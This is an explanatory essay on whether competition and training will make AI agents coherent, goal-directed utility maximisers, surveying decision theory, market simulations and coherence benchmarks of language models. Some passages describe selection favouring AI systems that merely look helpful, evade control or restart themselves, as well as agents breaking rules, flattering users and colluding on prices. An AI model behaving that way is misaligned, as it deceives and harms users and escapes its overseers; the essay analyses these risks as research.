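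Yudkowsky extends the argument to risky choices. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss decides whether the person gets to play. If a switch selected the prize and was set to $1 million, such a person would pay a penny before the toss to move it to the $5 million gamble. If she then won the toss, she would pay another penny to move it back. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility must be giving something up in this way, though the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that the theorems show this.

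*Optimized agent appears coherent* argues that advanced AI agents will still be inconsistent in some ways, because perfect coherence takes too much computing for any real agent. But people should not expect to be able to name a specific inconsistency in advance. If they can easily foresee that an agent will waste money in some way, the process that made the agent so capable should already have removed that flaw.

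The same page lists exceptions. A training process might produce a very capable agent and still leave one kind of inconsistency in place. Some inconsistencies might do too little harm to justify even the small amount of computing needed to remove them, much as most shoppers' contradictions cost them almost nothing. And developers might build a powerful system by running fixed methods on a lot of hardware, while preventing the system from changing itself.

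### From fewer contradictions to stronger goals

Even a perfectly coherent agent might be harmless, depending on what it prefers. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, since every pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts this but replies that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely.

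Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week without the morning classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it internally favours better memberships and more money, and weighs the two differently each time it compares them, it is wasting money by its own standard. Settling on one set of weights would stop the waste.

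Grace's argument can be set out in six steps:

1. An agent with conflicting preferences sometimes gives up things it values and gets nothing for them.
2. This gives the agent or its makers a reason to remove the conflict, and gives less conflicted rivals an advantage.
3. The agent already favours some outcomes over others, such as more money, points or clicks. (This is the step that needs an initial goal.)
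4. Removing the conflict usually produces a less conflicted version of the same agent. If it treated a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue balls, it will probably settle on about 12. It is unlikely to lose interest in balls and want to ride a dolphin.
5. A less conflicted agent works against itself less, so it pushes harder towards the outcomes it already favoured.
6. Pressure for coherence is therefore also pressure for goal-directedness, which means consistently acting to bring about certain outcomes across many situations.

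The fifth step is easiest to see in a company that rotates through three chief executives with different priorities. It tries to expand into textiles one week and cuts everything unrelated to its main business the next, so it makes less progress than it would under any one of the three.

The argument doesn't apply without the third step, because a program that responds to requests out of something like habit, with no preference about what happens afterwards, loses nothing by its own standard when its responses conflict. AI Impacts therefore expects pressure towards goal-directedness only in agents that are already minimally goal-directed. An agent trained to earn money or complete tasks can easily meet this condition. But because the argument assumes some goal-directedness, it explains only how goals might get stronger, not where they come from.

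The second step is also questionable. An agent with circular preferences approved of every swap, so it could conclude that losing the money was fine. Grace says it isn't clear that such an agent should want to change, though she guesses that in practice many would. She also says nobody knows how strong the pressure to become coherent is, and it evidently hasn't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She doesn't treat this as decisive, because computers have quickly learned other things that took human evolution just as long.

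### Four routes to a more coherent agent

Grace says these losses could change AI agents in three ways: the agent reforms itself, its makers reform it, or coherent rivals beat it. In a market, rivals could win because buyers switch to them or because firms run by worse agents fail. These four routes don't all favour the same kind of agent.

An agent that revises itself would pursue its existing goals with less waste, but the revision wouldn't bring those goals closer to what its owner wants. The agent also has to be able to change its own preferences to revise itself this way. An agent that can't retrain itself could still protect its money by following a rule about trades, as the woman with A, B and C could, but its preferences would stay circular.

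Developers can change an agent's behavior without any theory of rationality. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks cheaply, a habit of paying for circular taxi rides will lower its score and fade. *Optimized agent appears coherent* makes this point, which also applies to agents that have no preferences of their own. Grace imagines a user who won't pay $13 for a red ball, but whose AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI is perfectly coherent, but the user has a good reason to want it changed. Training selects for agreement with whatever the developer measures, so a contradiction that never affects the score can persist however much the agent is trained.

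Buyers can cancel an agent that wastes their money, so they favour agents that visibly give good results for the price. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulated such a market, in which language-model agents competed for freelance work and built reputations. The agents that did well stood out for making coherent long-term plans, assessing their own skills accurately and keeping track of rivals. This is mild support for the view, because a coherent plan for winning work is much narrower than a single stable ranking of outcomes. The finding may also apply less to shopping agents, because a client can inspect a finished job, while a shopper may never learn about a cheaper item the agent missed.

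Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an agent's value to its buyer also depends on which agents other people have bought. One type might work especially well with copies of itself, while another might earn money by exploiting the first. The ability to exploit would then help sell the second type, and buyers of the first would have a strong reason to switch. A developer might also succeed by selling pricing agents that are good at keeping prices high together, which helps the shops that use them at their customers' expense. Hadfield and Koh therefore treat how competition will affect the design of agents as an open question for economists.

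The last way competition could make AI agents coherent is through firms. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. They are mainly concerned with the legal problem of penalising agents that can copy themselves, merge and vanish. An A-corp would give courts something stable to penalise, because it would hold the money its agents need to achieve anything, and even to pay for the computing they run on.

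Whichever agent holds the A-corp's digital key controls its money and can give other agents limited permissions. Suppose an agent told to book a flight to Istanbul gives full control to one told to book a flight to Copenhagen. Each then has a reason to spend the budget before the other does. Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp like this to run out of money and "die". They predict that careful agents will share control only with agents that have the same goals, and that most A-corps in which agents with different goals share control will fail. The surviving A-corps would each pursue one coherent set of goals.

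This selects for coherent organisations, which can contain agents that disagree. A company can employ a stock clerk who doesn't share the founder's vision, as long as the clerk can't spend the company's money, and Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to do the same with cheaper, less trustworthy agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) lists the standard requirements for selection as variation, inheritance and different rates of reproduction. Without inheritance, every new A-corp would have to work out its own controls from scratch, and earlier bankruptcies wouldn't improve them.

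### Why agents may respond more than consumers

People face similar pressures, most of which work slowly. There are four reasons to think AI agents would change faster, but each holds only under certain conditions.

A person can find a good excuse for each broken plan, but a developer can log every step an agent takes and search thousands of attempts for the same mistake. The developer needs access to the log, though, and won't have it if customers run the model on their own computers, which Hadfield and Koh note is possible with openly released models. Someone also has to recognise the mistake, and the log of the gym purchases would show three decisions that look sensible.

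A single correction can reach every copy of an agent, whereas each cardholder has to learn about late fees individually. Hadfield and Koh expect firms to duplicate improvements across their agents. Doing so could make even small flaws worth fixing. A flaw that costs each user $1 a month is hardly worth a user's attention, but across two million users it costs $24 million a year, and one round of retraining might remove it.

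However, a developer has a reason to remove the flaw only if the developer gains from doing so. That is probably the case if users complain, leave or sue. But if the developer receives the money users lose, say as a commission on purchases they didn't need, it profits from the flaw as a hotel profits from overpriced parking.

Copies of an agent also make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Anyone who found a way to exploit one copy could try it on all the others. That raises the potential loss, which gives the developer more reason to find the flaw first.

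Developers also replace their models within months. AI agents could go through dozens of generations in the 40 years that the present-biased saver took to fall to half of his rival's wealth. But frequent replacement makes agents more coherent only if each new model keeps the old one's corrections, and if developers or buyers choose between models partly by how much the models waste.

Finally, an agent that loses its money has no wage to restore it, as a household does. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), language-model agents have no income except what they earn from tasks. They bid for the right to work on a task, and an agent that runs out of money leaves the market for good. Suppose an agent starts with $100 and always bids $12 for a task that brings in $10 on average, including whatever the next agent pays to take the task over. It loses an average of $2 each time it wins a bid, so it will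 typically run out of money after about 50 tasks. *Economy of Minds* proves that if the same kind of task keeps coming up and its payoffs don't change, bankruptcy and replacement push the surviving bids towards what the task is worth to the best agent available.

The agents in the theorem never change their bids, so the market improves without any of them learning, as in Alchian's example of the travellers leaving Chicago. But the bankrupt agent, like Bob with the fair coin, was wrong about a value rather than inconsistent, since it would have bid $12 every time.

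Most agents that work for people are also funded by their users' wages. When a shopping agent wastes its user's money, the user's next salary payment refills the account. The owner of a failing A-corp could likewise put in more money. Bankruptcy therefore disciplines only agents that depend on their own earnings and that nobody rescues.

### Training a model against a trader

Developers can address exploitable inconsistencies during training, before customers lose money. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes having a simulated trader search a language model's answers for Dutch books, and penalising the model for any profit the trader can guarantee.

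Suppose a model gives a 70 percent probability to the statement that one mountain is higher than another, and 50 percent to the statement that it isn't. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader sells the model half a share in each statement at prices that match its probabilities, 35 cents for the first and 25 cents for the second, and collects 60 cents. Exactly one statement is true, so the trader pays out 50 cents and keeps 10.

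In general, the trader's guaranteed profit is the lowest value, across all the logically possible situations, of

x₁(w₁ − q₁) + x₂(w₂ − q₂) + …

Here q is the model's probability for a statement, w is 1 if the statement is true in that situation and 0 if it is false, and x is the number of shares bought, which is negative if the trader sells. The Dutch book is bounded because the trader can trade one share in total and can combine at most k logically related statements. Dragonevskiy counts a model as coherent to level k if no such trader can guarantee more than some small profit.

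At level two, the trader can compare a statement with its negation, or the same statement in two different wordings. Some contradictions appear only at level three. Suppose the model is 90 percent sure that A is higher than B and 90 percent sure that B is higher than C, but only 60 percent sure that A is higher than C. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, but the first two together imply that the third must be at least 80 percent. A trader who can use all three statements can guarantee a profit of about 7 cents per share traded.

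The number of possible combinations grows so quickly that no practical method is known for checking a large set of beliefs completely. Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level. If so, a model trained against a level-two trader should become coherent about new statements at level two but not improve at level three.

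Language models usually learn by predicting text, and Dragonevskiy proves that this can make them incoherent, however much text they train on. Suppose the training text comes from two authors. One asserts a claim and writes 80 percent of the formal texts, while the other denies it and writes 80 percent of the informal ones. A model that predicts these texts perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 80 percent in formal language and 20 percent in informal language. If the model trades at these probabilities, a trader can sell it a share that pays $1 if the claim is true for 80 cents, then reword the question and buy the share back for 20 cents.

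The main experiment used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. One version was trained only on factual questions. Another was also trained against the trader, with a further penalty for assigning probabilities far from the truth to statements known to be true or false. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, except those for the original model.

| | Original model | Trained on facts only | Also trained against the trader |
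|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's profit from a statement and its negation | 23.7¢ | 28.2¢ | 0.15¢ |
| Trader's profit from two question formats | 9.7¢ | 11.6¢ | 4.1¢ |
| Trader's profit from three-statement chains (not in training) | 0.36¢ | 2.0¢ | 0.15¢ |
| Accuracy on new factual questions | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

The prediction about generalisation was only partly right. The model became more coherent about statements it had not seen, but it also improved on chains like the one about A, B and C, which are at level three and should not have changed. In an earlier experiment, coherence on another level-three pattern, in which the trader compares two statements with their combination, stayed about the same as in the original model. Dragonevskiy thinks the improvement depends on the words in the training statements, such as "higher than", and not on the logical pattern.

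A model can also avoid losses in useless ways. In that earlier experiment, which had no penalty for straying from the truth, two of the four runs produced models that either put 50 percent on everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. The trader could make almost no money from either kind. Adding the penalty largely solved this for the small model. With a model about five times larger, one run in four still failed, although changing the settings seemed to help.

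In another experiment, the trader was a small neural network that had to learn which combinations of bets to make. At first, it split its budget about evenly between real Dutch books and decoys that could not guarantee a profit. By the end of training, it put 75 percent on the real ones. A developer might therefore not have to list every contradiction in advance, though the network chose from a prepared set of bets and did not search ordinary text.

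All of this concerns beliefs. The trader never offers to swap one thing the model might want for another, so a model could pass every test and still have circular preferences. As Dragonevskiy notes, someone who coherently believes that the Earth is flat is also safe from a trader who uses only logic.

Competition also might not lead developers to adopt such training. Both trained versions answered about the same share of factual questions correctly, so a buyer who compared them on accuracy would have little reason to pay more for the coherent one. Training on factual questions alone raised accuracy from 55 to 83 percent but made the model's answers about chains easier to exploit. If buyers choose models only on accuracy, developers could win customers with models less coherent than the ones they replace.

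## The view that competition will select AI agents for something else

The effect of competition on AI agents depends on what buyers and developers select them for. A developer that wins customers with an accurate model that contradicts itself is responding to competition just as much as one that removes contradictions. Critics also doubt that we could learn much about an agent's behavior from knowing it is coherent, or that a capable agent needs to be coherent to avoid losses.

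### A utility function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah's objection of 2018 rests on a simple construction. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. List what it would do in every possible situation, where a situation includes the whole history of the world up to that moment. Then define a utility function

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The robot scores 1 at every moment and no other behaviour scores as much, so it maximises this function. The same method works for the woman who trades A, B and C in a circle. If she values that exact series of swaps, she got what she wanted for her $3. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This traveller wanted to spend time in Paris, so the airline hasn't exploited them.

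So knowing that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't help predict what it will do. Predicting that also requires an assumption about what the agent values, such as how much money it ends up with. Under that assumption, paying $3 to get A back is a waste.

Shah accepts that people may well build agents that care about outcomes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, notes that AI agents are mainly trained by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward. Such training can discourage circular trades, but that prediction follows from the developer's choice of reward, not from coherence alone.

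Grace's reply to Shah depends on what an agent prefers internally. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody has a satisfactory account of what these internal preferences are in a real machine. Grace tentatively defines them as a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances, but this also describes behaviour, so Shah's construction applies to it too. Ngo thinks the missing piece is an explanation of what it means for a real agent to have coherent goals.

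Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and a similar score might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But the score would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver, because it has no clear meaning at the level of cells and tissues. This is a fair criticism of confident claims about the inner workings of future AI agents. It matters less for judging whether a shopping agent wastes money, since its owner can check the bank balance without a theory of the agent's goals.

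### Agents that cannot rank their options

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes a different step. The best-known theorem about expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences are those of an expected utility maximiser if and only if they meet four conditions. Losses and exploitation don't appear in the theorem. One condition, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can break this condition without ever having to lose anything.

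Thornley calls being unable to rank two options a preferential gap, which is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar.

Suppose an AI agent has booked its user a week in a mountain cabin for $1,000 (A). A travel company offers to swap A for a week by the sea at the same price (B), and then to swap B for the same cabin at $1,020 (A−). The agent prefers A to A−, but it has no preference between B and either cabin booking, because it can't rank the cabin against the sea and a $20 difference isn't enough to change that. It could therefore accept both swaps, leaving the user with the original cabin and $20 less.

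The agent can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It may still swap A for B, but it must then refuse A−, so it ends up by the sea and has lost nothing by its own standard.

This agent never has to act against a preference to follow the rule, whereas the woman with circular preferences could follow a similar rule only by refusing a swap she wanted. Thornley shows that the same is true of any agent that knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has no circles among the preferences it does have. Suppose such an agent turns down A and later has to choose between X and Y, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. Choosing Y would go against a preference only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A.

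Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points to a problem with continuity, another of the four conditions. An agent that breaks it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of some bad outcome, and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. Each penny reduces the agent's risk, so the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, though paying may be foolish. A bank might even prefer to have such an agent protect its customers' passwords. Bales is less convinced by Thornley on completeness, and suspects that the threat of exploitation does support that condition if the aim is only to predict how an agent will behave.

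### Gains that these agents might miss

An agent can avoid every loss and still miss chances to do better. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing pizzas. John values pepperoni at 3, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 1. David values anchovy at 3, pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1. They swap one pizza for another only if both approve, so together they act like an agent that prefers pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either.

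Suppose John and David start with mushroom on 20 evenings and anchovy on 80. On the mushroom evenings, someone offers them anchovy instead, and John vetoes the switch. On the anchovy evenings, someone offers them pepperoni, and David vetoes the switch. The table compares the result with two agreements they could make in advance.

| Agreement | Mushroom evenings | Anchovy evenings | Pepperoni evenings | John's total | David's total |
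|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 120 | 260 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 20 | 80 | 260 | 220 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives way a quarter of the time | 0 | 80 | 20 | 140 | 280 |

David would reject the middle agreement, but both of them gain from the last one, because they eat anchovy as often as before and get pepperoni instead of mushroom on 20 evenings. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has a reason to fill them in, and that once it has, it will maximise a utility function. They acknowledge some weak points in the argument. The pair in the example ignores the future when it trades but plans for it when it makes the agreement, and people who expected different offers might not find terms that suited them both.

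In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replies that an agent can collect such gains without filling the gaps in its preferences. Petersen's agent compares whole plans, discards any that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely from the rest. Over the 100 evenings, it would discard the plan of refusing every swap, because accepting all the anchovy and a quarter of the pepperoni is better by both John's standard and David's. It would not have to decide whether anchovy is better than mushroom. Petersen proves that such an agent accepts no sure losses and passes up no sure gains, even when it is uncertain what will happen next.

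The remaining dispute is whether an agent fills in the gaps in its preferences by choosing a plan. According to a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, it does so at the very start. Petersen describes a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict what it will reach, but it chose that direction arbitrarily. Petersen also considers agents that come across choices they had never thought of, and proves that some of their options stay unranked however many choices they face.

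A customer might not care who is right, because either kind of agent would follow a sensible plan on each task. The answer could still matter to developers, because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to build agents that are willing to be shut down. If that works, developers would have a reason to keep the gaps.

### What buyers pay for

Most buyers want an agent that does its job reliably, follows instructions, costs little and is pleasant to use. An agent can do all this without having one stable set of long-run goals.

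Suppose an agent runs errands for a user who values an hour of her time equally whatever she is doing. It will always pay up to $40 to save her an hour when it books flights, but never more than $10 to save her an hour of waiting at home for a delivery. It is perfectly reliable, because it treats each kind of job the same way every time. But one week it pays $35 extra for a flight that is an hour shorter and turns down a $12 delivery slot that would have saved her an hour of waiting. If it had made the opposite choices, she would have saved the same amount of time and spent $23 less.

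She would notice this only if she compared her flights with her deliveries. A developer that tested the agent on each job separately wouldn't notice it either. A rival could offer to save her the $23, but she would switch only if she could see the saving. She would probably care more about which agent makes fewer mistakes with bookings. Coherence doesn't guarantee reliability, since an agent that always looks for the cheapest flight may still misread one timetable in ten.

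Obedience can work against coherence. An agent with a thousand users should spend freely for one and save every cent for another, if that is what they want. One could say that it maximises obedience, but its choices are only as consistent with one another as its users' wishes are. An agent that has learned to agree with people can also be incoherent. It may tell one user that house prices will probably rise and another that they will probably fall. Both users are happy with their answers, even though a trader could make a Dutch book against the two forecasts.

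Coherence takes so much computing power that buyers who want cheap answers will accept less of it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a strict utility function would also make a language model less creative, because the model would reject any line of thought that didn't directly serve its goal. This is a better argument against crudely restricting what a model may consider than against coherence, since a coherent agent could explore odd ideas whenever doing so tends to help it achieve its goal.

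These points are most convincing for short, separate jobs. An agent that runs a shop for a year will lose money if it keeps changing how much it values stock against cash, and the owner will see the loss in the accounts. As agents take on longer jobs, buyers will probably demand consistency across more decisions. But the shop's owner is paying for stable priorities about one shop, and the agent can drop them when the job ends.

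### People as a counterexample

People are good evidence that an agent can be powerful without being coherent. They pay for gyms they don't visit and chase losses they planned to accept, but they also build companies and govern countries. Grace notes that people stubbornly contradict themselves on gambles like Yudkowsky's choice between $1 million and a chance of $5 million. An argument that infers coherence from intelligence alone must therefore be missing a step.

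The comparison is much less informative about how selection will affect AI agents, because markets have seldom selected among people in the relevant way. Someone who loses money to late fees still collects her wages, and her bank may profit from leaving her as she is. Nobody can replace her with a slightly less wasteful copy, as a developer can replace an agent. She also competes mostly with people who are about as inconsistent as she is, so people's success so far doesn't show how they would do against equally capable rivals that waste less.

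People may also have had reasons to stay inconsistent that don't apply to machines. Grace suggests, for example, that hypocrisy can benefit social animals. But hypocrisy might also benefit an AI agent whose continued use depends on pleasing people.

### Copies that share a risk

Even selection that acts directly on AI agents need not favour one consistent choice. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct when the two conflict. All copies of the agent face the same situation. The environment rewards completing the task in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 percent. Copies that made the rewarded choice multiply, and the others disappear.

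If each successful copy leaves two new ones, the results are as follows.

| Share of copies that choose the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | Dies out |
| 90% | 74% | 16% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |

Always choosing the task gives each copy the best chance of success. But if every copy does this, they all disappear the first time the environment rewards the rule. The population grows fastest when the share f of copies that choose the task maximises 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f), which happens at 80 percent. This is the Kelly rule that Ann followed when she bet on coins, with copies in place of dollars. Selection would then preserve agents that respond to the same situation in different ways.

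The result depends on all the copies getting the same random outcome. If each copy faced an independent 80 percent chance, those that always chose the task would multiply fastest. They also win in tests that reward only task completion, so a developer who selected agents on such tests could end up with agents that fail as soon as conduct matters.

Brennan and colleagues also consider an agent that weighs the task against the rule at a fixed rate, similar to the constant price per life that Yudkowsky recommended to the hospital administrator. But if the task becomes valuable enough, this agent will almost certainly break the rule, even where people never want it broken. A flat ban prevents this, although an agent that refused even the smallest risk of breaking a rule would violate the continuity condition. A mistaken ban can also do serious harm, because experience can't correct it.

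In the model, an agent can instead learn from experience how often people reward each choice, and its behaviour eventually matches what they want. Later training can undo this. Suppose an agent has seen people reward the rule 90 times and the task 10 times, and so chooses the task 10 percent of the time. If further training rewards only the task, the agent will choose it 25 percent of the time after 20 rounds and half the time after 80. Violations can therefore become common long before the agent chooses the task as often as the rule. An agent with twice as much experience would need 160 rounds to reach half.

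### Who controls the resources

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people. Helping takes resources that a system could have used to copy itself, so it must bring some advantage. In their model, helping can be an advantage when a failure hits many copies at once, because people may restore the helpful systems first.

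For example, suppose in four periods out of five, a selfish copy leaves three copies and a helpful one leaves two. In the remaining period all copies fail, and people restore the helpful ones but not the selfish ones. A family of copies then grows fastest if 60 percent of them are helpful. If selfish copies recover a fifth as often as helpful ones, the best share falls to 40 percent. If they recover more than about 43 percent as often, the best share is zero. Selfish copies might recover because people misjudge which systems are helpful or because the systems learn to restart themselves.

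Lo and Zhao find several ways that helpful AI systems could lose their advantage. As AI systems multiply, people have less help to give each one. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort and benefits everyone, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Heavy penalties for selfish systems can favour those that only look helpful or that evade control. Selection might also favour systems that help people, but too little for people to survive alongside them.

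This model describes AI systems that reproduce according to their success. It is closer to Arbel and colleagues' self-funding companies than to today's market, where developers decide what to train. But in both cases, agents have a reason to serve whoever pays for their computing power only as far as the payer can tell good service from bad.

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about users who can choose between biased AIs. Suppose a doctor can consult two AIs, each sponsored by the maker of a different drug. Each AI values a drug by its benefit to the patient, plus 3 points if its sponsor makes the drug.

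| Treatment | Benefit to the patient | Value to the first AI | Value to the second AI | Average of the two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company's drug | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Second company's drug | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

The average is always 1.5 points above the benefit to the patient, so the biases cancel out. In general, the model requires that the user's utility u be close to a weighted average of the AIs' utilities plus a constant:

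u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

In one version, the user tests all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best. Suppose the doctor's current AI gives poor advice. Better advice would benefit her patients and therefore raise the average of the two AIs' utilities, so at least one AI would gain. That AI can win her business by giving the better advice, so poor advice won't last. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the user does about as well as she would with an AI that fully shared her aims.

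They also tested whether the biases of real models cancel out. A language model rated 1,000 ethical scenarios with one prompt, which stood in for a person, and then with up to 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfect AIs. The best weighted average of the AIs' ratings matched the person's substantially better than any single AI's ratings did. Film ratings and opinion surveys gave similar results. These tests involved no competition, but in separate simulations of competing AIs, users did at least as well as the theory predicted.

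Biases don't cancel if all the AIs lean the same way. Suppose exercise would help the patient more than either drug, but both companies earn money from every prescription through a pharmacy chain they own together. Both AIs might then have nothing to gain from recommending exercise, and the doctor might never hear about it. For competition to help, she also has to be able to tell which AI serves her best. That is much harder than comparing room prices, which many hotel guests get wrong.

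Each AI in the model has stable preferences from the start, so the model can't show that competition makes agents coherent. Competition also doesn't change what the AIs prefer. They give the doctor good advice because she compares them, and if she stopped, each would have a reason to push its sponsor's drug again.

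## How consistent current AI models are

Real language models may not have the stable preferences that Collina and colleagues assume. On most tests, more capable models contradict themselves less when they estimate probabilities or choose between pairs of options. On some other tests, capability makes little difference, and on a few, more capable models do worse.

### Dutch books against forecasts

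*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests how much a trader could be guaranteed to win by betting against 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. For each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), the researchers showed each model the previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's return into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "a small move in either direction". They asked about each event in a separate session, as different users might, so the model couldn't check one answer against another.

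In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the probability was 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for a small move in either direction. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. Suppose a share in each event is priced at its stated probability and pays $1 if the event happens. A trader buys a third of a share in the small fall and a third in the small rise for 26.11 cents, and sells a third of a share in the combined event for 27.22 cents. Whatever happens, the payout on what she bought covers what she owes on what she sold, so she keeps 1.11 cents. She has traded one share in total, so her profit is 0.0111 per unit staked.

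This figure also measures how far the answers are from being coherent. Raising each of the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the larger one by the same amount would make them coherent, but changing each by less than 0.0111 would not.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On a typical stock-day, at least one of Mistral's probabilities would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make its answers coherent. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the trader was guaranteed a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, which is more than rounding could produce.

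The other 13 models were GPT-OSS-20B, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra), Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Llama-4 Maverick. The test covers fairly recent models, but the most coherent of them was an open model from August 2025, which did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

More coherent models also made more accurate forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is expected, because a forecaster who knew the true odds would also be coherent. But a coherent forecast can still be inaccurate, as Bob's losing bets on a fair coin showed. The models also differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. The guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100, while the average squared error of the forecasts varied only from 0.197 to 0.216.

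Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant notes from the person asking to the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B. These notes could make its answers about ten times less coherent. Even mentioning a coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70 percent had some effect. Among the most harmful were a note expressing optimism about the stock and another expressing a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. The notes may have done harm because the same one came with every question. If a note pulls every answer towards 70 percent, it does so for both an event and its opposite, which can't both be that likely.

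Asking about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all the incoherence, so the model could make its answers consistent when it saw the questions together. Repeating the questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95 percent of answers were identical all five times and the contradictions mostly recurred. Questions that linked two stocks added another 0.0024 to the guaranteed profit, more than the model's original average. All these experiments used one model and one kind of forecast, so other models may respond differently.

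### Circular choices

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), is the best-known evidence that AI models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. If a model chose at random, its preferences among any three outcomes would be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) a quarter of the time. The largest models' preferences were circular less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models' choices between gambles also fitted expected utility theory more closely.

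These models only had to say what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models act on their choices, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model chose between two questions, mostly from Quora, and then had to answer the one it chose. Circles were again rarer in more capable models (correlation −0.67).

Some of the circles arose because weaker models tend to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of what it is. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with tasks from real occupations, the trend almost disappeared. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because a circle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for judging whether a trader could exploit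 the model. But a model that always picks the first option has no conflicting goals to reconcile, so its improvement is little evidence that goals become more coherent.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) offers another explanation for circles. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a circle, as can happen when people with different preferences vote.

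If a model's choices reflected a single ranking plus random noise, and the noise was independent and of the same kind for every option, then a model that chose A over B and B over C two-thirds of the time would choose A over C at least as often. Chawla and colleagues tested this by having seven open models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might hit. The models broke the rule by more than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

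The number of rankings needed to describe a model's choices varied widely. On the runaway car, DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices required nearly five, while Gemma 4 31B's required only one. Human answers required between two and three. Gemma 4 31B's choices about jokes required about three rankings, so a model can be consistent about ethics without being consistent about humour.

The extra rankings don't always reflect competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among American cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This contradiction came from confusion about a fact, and better knowledge would remove it without changing any preference. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors linked across comparisons could look like several rankings.

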